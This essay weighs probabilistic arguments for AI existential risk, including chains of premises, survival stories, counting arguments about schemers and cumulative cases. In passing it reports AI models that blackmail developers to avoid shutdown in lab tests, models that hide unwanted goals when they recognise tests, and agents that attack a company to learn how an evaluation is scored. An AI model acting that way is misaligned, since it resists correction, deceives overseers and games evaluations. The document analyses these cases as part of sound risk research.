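"Fallacy" is a strong word for this, since the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem that holds for six stages as well as for two. One successful outsider doesn't show that Silver was wrong either, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Carlsmith also defends his method by arguing that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things it depends on, and that possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. People who refuse to divide the question still have to produce a probability, and an overall impression of doom may be no more reliable than separate impressions of the six stages.

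*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* observes that the reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make an estimate too high. A disjunctive argument offers several routes to its conclusion, any of which is enough. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent ways AI might destroy humanity, each with a real probability of 0.5%. The total probability is about 5%, but if the person feels uneasy about going below 5% for any of them, the estimate becomes about 40%. Hanania's reader had the same problem in mind. Long lists of stages and long lists of routes both magnify small errors, and whether the estimate comes out too low or too high depends on which kind of list someone chose to write.

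### When some of the premises are false

Zoellner's reasoning, as set out above, depends on the premise that a conclusion is no more probable than all the steps being true together. That is false in general. If the steps imply the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as the steps are together, and it may well be more probable, because it can be true even when some of the steps are false.

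Let A stand for "all the premises are true" and C for the conclusion. Then:

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the premises are all true with a probability of only 0.2. If they are, the conclusion follows, so P(C|A) is 1. If at least one premise is false, suppose that the conclusion still has a probability of 0.1. Then:

P(C) = 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28

The argument's premises are probably not all true, but the conclusion is nearly three times as probable as it would be if any premise were false. A critic who refuted one premise would lower the conclusion's probability only to 0.1.

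The 0.1 needs its own justification. It represents every other reason to believe the conclusion, and someone who can't think of any should choose a smaller number. Carlsmith gives some examples. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, release one by accident, or lose control to a system that doesn't quite fit his definition. He would add "a percentage point or two" to his 5% to allow for such cases. That implies a probability of only 1% or 2% for this sort of catastrophe if one of his six premises is false, so he thinks his list covers most of the danger from power-seeking AI before 2070.

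His estimate also leaves out dangers that don't involve power-seeking AI at all, such as Nielsen's doomsday cult.

### Applying the test to survival

Any suspicion of long arguments also applies to long arguments that humanity will be fine. Cappelen and colleagues start from the simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of these premises, and they describe four ways to do so, which they call survival stories. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. If alignment succeeds, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. If oversight succeeds, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us.

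The authors compare this to tossing four coins, one after another. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and dies out only if all four land tails. Each story therefore gets a probability that supposes the earlier ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity's destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
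| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

Hanania also treats doom as the failure of every way out, but he doesn't assume that the earlier ways out have failed when he considers the next one. Carlsmith also rewrote his six premises as six ways for things to turn out well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. So it is partly the writer's choice whether to describe the same possibilities as a string of things that must go wrong for doom or as several routes to survival.

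A survival story can itself depend on many claims all being true. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, and oversight would have to work for all that time. Even if the chance of a fatal failure were only one in a thousand each year, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 37%. This assumes that the risk never falls, though better AI might help make AI safer. They reply that safety and danger will not increase at the same rate, so there will still be periods when the danger is ahead. A ban would have to last just as long, and every country with an interest in breaking it would have to comply.

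They conclude that only an unreasonably confident optimist could rule out a significant risk. If a plateau has at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems will appear. Keeping the total risk below 5% would then require alignment and oversight to have more than a 75% chance of success between them. It is fair to hold an optimist to that figure, but the calculation doesn't show that it is too high. Someone impressed by how well today's chatbots follow instructions might readily accept it.

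The method can also overstate the danger. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For example, many powerful AIs might pursue aims that conflict with ours but stop one another from taking over. Dung says that just adding a fifth story called "everything else" wouldn't fix this, because nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains. He therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk and an argument like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

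In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but they doubt that it's much too high. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd for the friend to stay away for a completely different reason. But we know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside superintelligence, so a fifth story might well matter. If it had an even chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, it would halve every figure in the last column of the table.

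Dung's bounds also depend on the accuracy of the numbers that go into them. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no view about the four layers of safety should expect a higher risk than the simple calculation gives, because of how the layers relate to one another. He adds that nobody is sure what all the possible outcomes are. Carlsmith's 5% also can't be used as the low end of a range with the figures of Cappelen and colleagues above it, because the estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith stops at 2070 and counts permanent disempowerment, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and don't count a future in which AIs hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

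### What is left of the case against length

The multiplication rule limits how confident a single chain of premises can make anyone, and it is a bigger obstacle to claims of high probability. To support a 90% chance of catastrophe, the eight premises about AI in the previous section would need an average probability (geometric mean) of nearly 99%, each given the ones before it. To support a 10% chance, they would need an average of about 75%. The argument's length is therefore a serious problem for someone who concludes from this argument alone that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but much less of a problem for someone who says that the risk is too high to ignore.

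Zoellner puts the probability of doom at 2% to 20%, which he considers very low. The eight premises would give that result if their probabilities averaged between 61% and 82%. Someone could therefore think each premise more likely than not and still reach Zoellner's estimate.

Anyone who uses a long argument to show that catastrophe is likely has to defend either high probabilities for its premises or other routes to the same conclusion. A critic can count the premises to find out how strong each one has to be, but still has to show that at least one of them is weaker than that.

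## The short arguments on offer and what they leave out

Many people have published short arguments that AI is an existential risk. Their conclusions range from the claim that AI could go very badly to the claim that it will very probably kill everyone.

### Rapid change

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is about as cautious as such an argument can be. Its author thinks the usual arguments assume far too much without saying so, and tries to manage with two premises:

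1. AI will probably change every part of life faster than anything has since our species began.
2. Change that fast is hard to steer, especially when the technology is new and many powerful parties want different things.

So the change could turn out very badly for people.

The author deliberately leaves out how likely that is. Hardly anyone could disagree with the conclusion, but it would hold even if the chance were one in a billion. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, since the second is close to common sense.

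*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a similar argument, that AI will have very large effects and that large effects tend to bring large risks. An obvious objection is that the world's electricity supply also has very large effects, but it isn't generally considered a threat to civilisation.

One reply is that speed makes the difference. People need time to make choices, so if events move fast enough, people will make hardly any choices that matter, and a future they didn't choose will probably be bad. But AI could also help people understand events and respond more quickly. How fast the change would be is also unclear. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that technology already helps to improve technology, so finding a feedback loop isn't enough to justify confidence in disaster. That confidence also requires evidence that the loop runs quickly.

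*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a longer version with five claims. The first four are that AI could replace human workers in some of the most valuable fields, that this could transform society, that AI's contribution to AI research could make the transformation extremely fast, and that such a change would bring major problems, including existential risks. The fifth is that people can make progress on these problems and too few are trying. The two-premise argument leaves out the fifth claim, which is the only one that bears on whether anyone should act.

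### A second species

Richard Ngo starts *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) with an argument that fits in a paragraph. He argues that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that keep people in control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity could end up as the second most powerful species on Earth.

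In *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) treat this as the strong version of the argument from large effects. Its extra strength comes from the historical claim that people rule the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals.

Grace doubts that claim. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is richer because people have shared and stored their discoveries over many generations. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society.

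This objection may not be very reassuring. Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at working together. If so, they would have the advantages that she thinks made people powerful. But they would still depend on what society allowed them to do, and people could refuse to give them money, property or legal rights.

Ngo admits that his paragraph relies on vague concepts, and he wrote about 15,000 words to make them clearer. The longer version holds that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

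1. People will build superintelligent AIs.
2. These AIs will act on their own in pursuit of large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo says he is least confident in the second premise, even assuming the first is true. He worries that he may have imagined AIs as too much like people, but he doesn't see how to avoid this entirely, because human success also depended on a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and anyone predicting what AIs will do has to think about what would drive them.

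Grace objects to this premise because goals come in degrees. Her examples range from a thermostat to a system that renovates your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could fall between these extremes. She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as going north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so. Many customers might prefer that, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

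She also replaces "superhuman AI" with "corporations" in the standard argument, and it still reads surprisingly well. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people want, and they can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One could answer that corporations are made of people, or that they aren't clever or single-minded enough to take over. Grace accepts that these may be good answers, but says they then have to be part of the argument about AI. That argument would need an account of how clever or single-minded a system must be before people can no longer control it.

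### Simple cases with several steps

Linchuan Zhang (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, offers what he calls the simplest argument he knows. The fourth step is the conclusion:

1. The biggest technology companies are building AIs that will outdo people at almost every task of economic or military value.
2. Many of these AIs will pursue goals in the real world instead of just answering questions.
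3. Nobody can specify what they will want or check what they will do.

So this could end very badly.

Zhang states the four steps in 74 words, but his essay runs to roughly 2,500. When he reposted it as *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, he said it had ended up "longer and more detailed". Much of the extra length is for readers who picture future AI as a very clever chatbot. Zhang writes that an AI that gives superb advice about running a factory would be useful, but one that runs the factory itself, including hiring and firing workers, would be more useful still. Companies and armies therefore have a strong incentive to build AIs that act.

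The third step of his case is the most open to attack. He concludes from the way developers train their models that AIs will have goals "at least somewhat different" from human ones. Soon afterwards he describes them as wanting things "different enough" from what we want that they would reshape the world against us. He says that slightly different wants would be enough, but gives little reason to believe it.

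Grace had already questioned that step. People's values differ, yet most of us don't regard a future shaped by other people's values as a catastrophe. So an AI's values could presumably differ a fair amount from ours without causing disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, might lead to a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks badly wrong without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever do. If an AI learned her values as well as AI has learned faces, she thinks it might act on them better than she does.

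One weakness of the comparison is that anyone can see whether a picture includes the nose, whereas Zhang says AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them and hide signs of unwanted goals. Grace agrees that an AI which only pretended to share our goals might want almost anything. So one of the most important questions in the argument is whether training is likely to produce such an AI, and the four steps leave it out.

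Reardon begins *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* by arguing that if you think nuclear weapons, biological weapons or climate change are existential risks, you should think the same of advanced AI. He reasons that human intelligence produced those dangers, and AI would give us far more intelligence, far sooner. Nielsen's doomsday cult is a danger of this kind. Reardon's opening argument makes no claim about what AIs will want.

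Reardon's argument assumes that intelligence helps attackers at least as much as defenders. He acknowledges some reason to think that AI will favour defence, but replies that nobody can be confident of this, and that the balance between attack and defence is already bad enough to make a huge increase in intelligence unwise. He leaves open what human intelligence is, whether AI resembles it, and whether intelligence was really what produced nuclear weapons. Grace's remarks about the Manhattan Project suggest that the last question is a serious one. A reader who doubts that nuclear war or climate change could end humanity also has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

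Another four-step case comes from a blogger who thinks Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides obscure a fairly simple argument. We will build superintelligent AI, it will have long-term goals, we will fail to give it the goals we want, and it will then kill everyone or do something similarly bad. He thinks none of these steps is obviously false. If each has a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of doom is about 6%. His own estimates of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70% also come to about 6%. But his first 50% is for superintelligence within ten years, while his conclusion is about the next few decades, so by his own reasoning the final figure should be higher.

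He thinks the least likely step is that we fail to align AI, but the last step needs at least as much defence. He supports it by saying that most goals, taken to the limit, involve wiping us out. Grace doubts that many goals are worth taking that far. She would like some good romance, for instance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it would be so expensive and difficult that she never considers it. World conquest may be easier for an AI, but it would have to be enormously easier to be the best way to achieve an ordinary goal. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might persuade everyone to buy absurd amounts of stuff without having a good reason to kill them.

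The blogger also cites chess, where the best human players have no hope of beating the best programs. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas people in a conflict with AI would start with nearly all the money, property and legal authority. Grace notes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but have no obvious control over them.

### From a chance to a near certainty

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is much more ambitious. Bensinger writes about AI that can reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as people can, which he calls STEM-level AGI. His argument, slightly simplified, is:

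1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without those breakthroughs, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make them capable of killing everyone.
4. If neither kind of breakthrough is likely to come in time, and the first three premises are true, these systems will very probably kill everyone.
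5. Very probably, neither will come in time.

So these systems will very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger expects this within five years of the technology's invention, and perhaps within three months. He calls each of his first three premises a "strong default", which allows for exceptions. If those three and the fifth each have a 90% probability, given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. For that chance to reach 90%, each would need a probability of about 97%. In the fourth premise, he simply asserts that the conclusion is very likely anyway.

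He defends the claim that these systems will have goals partly by defining goals broadly. A system only has to steer towards outcomes. It can have several goals, or unstable ones, and it needn't be conscious. He also argues that original science is so difficult that a system must focus relentlessly on whatever will solve the problem, and that a system which plans its own thoughts so carefully will be hard to stop from planning events in the outside world. That is a reasonable answer to Grace's example of a household robot, which could do little original physics. But such a broad definition makes it less obvious that having a goal would lead a system to kill anybody. A system might steer steadily towards a proof or a better battery without considering anything else.

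Bensinger claims only that, for most goals, a system would kill everyone if it saw a way to do so that was reliable enough and took few enough resources. This avoids Grace's point about the resources needed to conquer the world, but it makes the argument depend more on the third premise, which has to establish that the killing would be reliable and take few resources. Grace thinks this depends on the total amount of thinking that AI systems do. If their combined capability were slightly above von Neumann's, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if it matched that of a million human civilisations. We need some idea of the amount to judge either the premise or the claim about capability that supports it.

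Erhardt's version for analytic philosophers has sixteen numbered statements. It concerns an AI's utility function, which is a rule that ranks possible outcomes by how much the AI values them. The central part is:

1. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
2. If so, an unreliable way of choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one.
3. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard method of training, which changes a network little by little to reduce its errors.
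4. Gradient descent is an unreliable way to choose a utility function.

So developers will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.

Further statements support the first and fourth premises. Resources are limited, so satisfying one utility function as far as possible leaves less for any other. Evolution, which Erhardt compares to gradient descent, gave people various desires that used to have much the same effect as a goal of spreading their genes, but it didn't give them that goal. Erhardt warns that not every step is deductively valid.

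Competition for the same resources doesn't establish much hostility, since rivals can compromise. The second premise is weaker still, because an unreliable archer often misses the target, but the arrow still lands near it rather than at a random spot.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

Counting arguments go from the number of bad possibilities to the probability of a bad result. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) criticises one that Carlsmith had discussed. It concerns "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. According to the argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could do well with almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

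Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 additions of two four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible pairs. A network could get all 992 right in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which give wrong answers to most of the remaining sums. Judging by that count, the network should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add them. Ordinary training somehow avoids networks that fail on new examples, even though such networks exist. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

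Belrose and Pope say the underlying mistake is to assume that possibilities are equally probable when you have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

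| How the line is chosen | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick its two ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle | 1/2 |
| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

All three methods are random, so we can't get an answer until we know how the line is drawn. Similarly, nobody can tell how likely a hostile goal is just by imagining all possible goals.

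A commenter objected that almost any way of listing goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless you build in a lot of information about people. The post's author replied that the selection process matters far more than the count, and gave an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible stretches of DNA that could produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. The commenter largely agreed and offered made-up numbers. A superintelligence assembled at random would have almost no chance of being friendly, but the chance might be 20% once it had learned from human data and 50% after further training. On those numbers, nearly all the useful information comes from what training does.

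Belrose and Pope go too far when they say that counting provides no evidence. Carlsmith told them he preferred a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". They reply that people could once have made the same argument about networks failing on new examples. That is true, but it would have been sensible to take that possibility seriously until experiments with large networks showed otherwise.

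It is harder to test a network's goals than to test whether it can add. New sums will show whether it can add, but a schemer that recognised a new test of its goals as a test would pass that too. Belrose and Pope answer that we shouldn't imagine a hidden goal behind the behaviour, because "goal" is just our name for certain patterns of behaviour, and training shapes the behaviour directly. They compare this to an old puzzle about whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots. Evolution didn't favour one aim over the other, because a frog with either aim gets fed.

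But the difference matters a great deal if the frog is in a room full of drifting black pellets. Belrose and Pope accept that nobody knows which of an AI's patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Counting possible goals can't settle which will, so it gives us a reason to worry about hostile AI but no good reason to think it the most likely outcome.

### Short arguments and strong conclusions

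Short arguments for AI risk either reach a weak conclusion or leave a disputed premise undefended. The argument from rapid change is the clearest example of a weak conclusion, and Erhardt's central argument is the clearest example of an undefended premise. Reardon's argument is very short and concludes that AI is an existential risk, but it persuades only readers who already accept most of the assumptions it depends on.

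A better candidate is the argument from expert opinion in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Groups that ought to know something about the subject, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often give median estimates of around 0.4% to 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. The argument is short, includes a number and requires no theory of AI. But none of these groups has shown that it can forecast speculative events more than five years ahead, so this argument also rests on a disputed premise.

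A longer argument can still rely on a weak statement, as Erhardt's does despite having sixteen. Yudkowsky and Soares provide a better test of what length can do, because they make the same case in a sentence, in a book (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025) and in long online supplements.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its main claim in a 36-word sentence, which says that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim doesn't depend on whether anyone will build one, but otherwise it could hardly be stronger. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks it is plausible only if you imagine drawing a mind at random from all possible minds. Gyges compares this to the mistake creationists make when they calculate the odds of a protein forming by pure chance and ignore natural selection.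 AI developers start with human data and existing models and usually take small steps from there. Gyges agrees that they could build something dangerous, but sees no good reason to be nearly certain that they will.

The book didn't satisfy Barnett and colleagues either. They object to its stories, its unclear premises and its lack of a theory that evidence could refute. They call the argument "more of an extended metaphor" and say that Yudkowsky and Soares support it with an analogy to evolution. Some of the stories may help a newcomer, who needs to understand how an AI could end up with the wrong goals before asking how often that would happen. An analogy is much less help in working out how often it would happen.

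The supplements address questions that the book leaves open, including why an AI would pursue goals other than those its developers trained it to pursue. The answer begins with the statement that there are many ways to perform well in training. A commentator recognised this as the kind of argument that Belrose and Pope had criticised. The statement is true, and much milder than a claim about random minds, but a reader also needs to know which of those ways training tends to favour, and the supplements don't settle that dispute.

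Gyges is probably wrong to say that the whole position is fundamentally a counting argument. The analogy with evolution is about what one real selection process did and doesn't depend on how many minds are possible. A critic has to explain why training would work better than evolution did.

### Whether a serious chance is enough

After sixteen objections, Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She can imagine enough of the uncertainties turning out dangerously, but she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. Her position makes sense because most of her objections are about how much or how fast, such as how close to human values is close enough, or how much easier world conquest would be for an AI. Near certainty of disaster requires the alarming answer to nearly all of these questions, but a serious chance only requires the alarming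 answers to be reasonably likely, so a much shorter argument can support it.

That may also be enough to justify doing something. Ngo borrows an example from Stuart Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth within a century. The message might be a hoax, and the aliens might be friendly, but it would be foolish not to prepare. Ngo himself recommends only that people put serious effort into understanding the arguments and what they could do about them. He also warns against claiming that AI safety would still be a major priority if the probability of catastrophe were much less than 1%. If it were that low, he thinks the concepts and arguments would probably contain some basic confusion that people should clear up first.

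By that standard the argument from rapid change isn't enough, because it gives no probability. Its author recommends competent governments, a deep understanding of AI, peace and the rule of law, but most of these would be worth having anyway.

More expensive measures need more argument. Roughly speaking, a measure is worth its cost if:

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm of the disaster > cost of the measure

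The blogger's 6% is the chance of disaster, which is not in the formula. It limits how much any measure could reduce the risk, but a 6% risk that nobody could reduce would be no reason to spend money. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence has to show that the ban would lower the risk enough to outweigh whatever people would lose from it, and none of the short arguments addresses this.

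### What recent incidents have changed

Grace published her objections in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. For nearly every one, she described what the world might look like if she were right. In one, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as a caption into a picture, and companies easily avoid building anything that pursues goals. By February 2026, Zhang could point to Claude Code, an Anthropic product that carries out programming projects on its own, and to laboratory tests in which almost all the leading models would try to blackmail their developers to avoid shutdown.

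Real examples have since appeared too. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A writer can now argue in one sentence, by citing an event, that companies will build AIs that pursue goals, or that such AIs sometimes act outside their instructions. In 2023 Bensinger needed a long list of theoretical considerations and links to support the first claim, and today's much shorter argument is no weaker.

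The incidents do less to shorten the argument about superintelligence. Learning how a test is scored is a narrow aim, which an AI could have without caring about the world's long-term future. An AI that can break into a company may still be unable to overpower humanity. A writer who cites these incidents as evidence of a coming permanent loss of control still has to argue that more capable systems will have broader and more lasting aims, and that people will be unable to stop them. Doubters can cite the same incidents, since people found out what the agents had done. But if Zhang is right that AIs are getting better at recognising tests, a few years without more incidents wouldn't be very reassuring.

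## Cases built from many pieces of evidence

Someone could count the attack on Hugging Face as one piece of evidence among many that people will lose control of AI, though it doesn't show this by itself. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger answers Chalmers that the actual reason people expect ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". He thinks they started with some probability of ruin and changed it as they came across many lines of evidence. He adds that the observations that counted most differ from person to person and are hard to draw out accurately.

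If he is right, people who ask for premises and a conclusion are asking for the wrong kind of case. In a cumulative case, many pieces of evidence each make the conclusion more likely, but none of them proves it.

### Chains, cables and leaky buckets

In 1868, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised philosophers to reason with a cable instead of a chain ("Some Consequences of Four Incapacities", quoted in Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*). One weak link can break a chain, but the fibres of a cable can be "ever so slender" if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. Peirce understated the weakness of chains, since a chain of uncertain links is even less likely to hold than its weakest link.

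Criminal trials are the usual example. Law (2017), in *A cumulative case for existence of God*, imagines that Jones is on trial for murdering Smith. Jones had a motive and an opportunity but no alibi, fibres from his clothes were at the scene, an eyewitness says they saw him do it, and he confessed to a cellmate. If the eyewitness turns out to be unreliable, the other evidence may still be more than enough to convict him.

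Basil Mitchell, a philosopher and theologian, defended religious belief in this way in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973). Antony Flew, then a well-known atheist, had objected that failed proofs of God's existence don't add up to a successful one, just as ten leaky buckets won't hold water if one won't.

Flew's objection works only against arguments that give no support at all. Arguments that each give a little support can add up. *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (exapologist 2007) describes a murder with two suspects and eight pieces of evidence. No single piece makes it more probable than not that either suspect did it, but most of them raise the probability a little, and together they point to the first suspect. The philosopher Richard Swinburne used Flew's own metaphor to reply that ten leaky buckets will hold water if you jam them together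 so that the holes in each lie against solid parts of the next.

That reply also shows that a cumulative case can fail if all its pieces of evidence share the same weakness, just as water runs through stacked buckets if their holes line up.

Law complains that what theists call a cumulative case often isn't one. Arguments for any conclusion, including one about AI, can be mislabeled in the same way. If the conclusion needs every item on a list, the list is a chain, and calling it a cumulative case doesn't make it any stronger.

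### Five pieces of evidence

Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Let C be the conclusion and E a piece of evidence. Then:

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

The fraction is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Evidence that is twice as likely if the conclusion is true doubles the odds. Flew's leaky bucket corresponds to evidence that is equally likely either way, which leaves the odds unchanged.

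Suppose the prior, the probability before considering any of the evidence, is 5%, and that five independent pieces of evidence each double the odds:

| Pieces of evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

No single piece of evidence raises the probability of the conclusion to 10% by itself, but together they raise it to 63%. If a critic discredits one piece, the probability falls to 46%.

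If all five pieces instead restate one point, the first doubles the odds and the other four add nothing, so the probability rises only to 9.5%. Partial overlap gives something in between. If the first piece doubles the odds and each of the others raises them by only 20%, the result is about 18%. Anyone who claims 63% from five pieces of evidence therefore has to show that the pieces are independent, because most of that figure depends on it.

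Independence means more than being about different subjects. For the second piece of evidence, the fraction should really be:

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | not C and E₁)

How much a second piece of evidence adds to a case depends on how much you would learn from it if you already knew the first. If five researchers all fear AI because they read the same book, their fears count as roughly one piece of evidence. But related pieces of evidence can also be stronger together than separately. The police learn little about Jones from a size 12 bootprint at the scene, or from the fact that he wears size 12 boots, but the two facts together count against him.

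The prior matters as well, so two people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to worry. After the same five independent pieces, someone who started at 20% would be at 89%, while someone who started at 0.1% would be at only 3%.

The formula doesn't supply the numbers that go into it. Swinburne applied it to God in *The Existence of God* (1979). Gutenson's *What Swinburne Should Have Concluded* (1997) says that readers generally admire the book's rigour but find its conclusion disappointingly bland.

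### Forty-three reasons

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), the list of lethalities that Zoellner dismissed, gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. It looks like a cumulative case because it is long and, by his own account, poorly organised. In a revised version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he explains that the items contradict various false beliefs people hold about why humanity would survive.

So most of the items are arguments against a particular hope, such as that everyone will decide not to build AGI, that a weak and safe system will be enough, or that developers can learn from their mistakes and try again. The case works only if every such hope fails, so a critic who successfully defends one of them does much more damage than a defence lawyer who discredits one of six witnesses. Some of the items do overlap. Nine of them are arguments that looking inside AI systems won't make them safe, and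 that conclusion could still hold if several of the nine were wrong.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight people who work on AI safety at DeepMind gave their views on each item in the list, and their responses show how much the items depend on one another. One agreed that a weak system won't be enough "assuming #4", the claim that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI. In another comment, a respondent accepted the claim that developers will have to run systems capable of killing everyone, but only if weak systems aren't enough. The third claim therefore depends on the first, and the first depends on #4, which everyone who commented on it either found unclear or mostly disagreed with.

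Other items overlap. One respondent thought that item 21, the claim that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, was similar to items 8 and 15. Four of the items between 15 and 22 rely on the same example, human evolution, which Yudkowsky himself calls "our one data point". If each of these four independently doubled the odds, together they would raise a 5% prior to 46%. If that example is their only support, they might raise it only to 9.5%, and showing that the comparison with evolution is misleading would weaken all four.

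The eight respondents also often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* says the survey should have asked for two separate scores. One respondent called a statement about dangerous situations "misleadingly true". Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim about the first "dangerous" attempt becomes a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure kills everyone. A truism is true whether or not AI will kill us, so it doesn't change the odds that it will. The respondents broadly agreed with many of the items, including the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could easily take over. But they disagreed with several items that Yudkowsky needs in order to show that catastrophe is unavoidable, so they had no reason to share his near certainty.

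Yudkowsky writes that nearly all the lethality comes from having to get things right on the first critical try, so a reader with limited time knows to start there. He doesn't rank the other 42 reasons in the same way.

The revised version has a new opening, which calls the basic argument extremely simple: people will probably soon build AIs much smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous. The long list then supports the claim about danger. The publisher evidently came to think that even a case with 43 parts needs a short statement of what the parts are meant to show.

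### A hundred reasons on each side

Zoellner ignores long lists of reasons for AI doom because he suspects cherry-picking and could answer a hundred such reasons with as many against it. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, he says the proper way to average over all the arguments is to survey many experts or consult a prediction market.

Zoellner does count the short, "weak" arguments, but he gives them one bit of evidence in total because he thinks most of them rephrase the same point. He says this bit, which doubles the odds, would raise a prediction market's 13% to 30%. The correct figure is 23%, since odds of 13 to 87 become 26 to 87. He seems to have mistaken the doubled odds, about 0.30 to 1, for a probability. The error doesn't affect his reasoning about overlap, which is sound.

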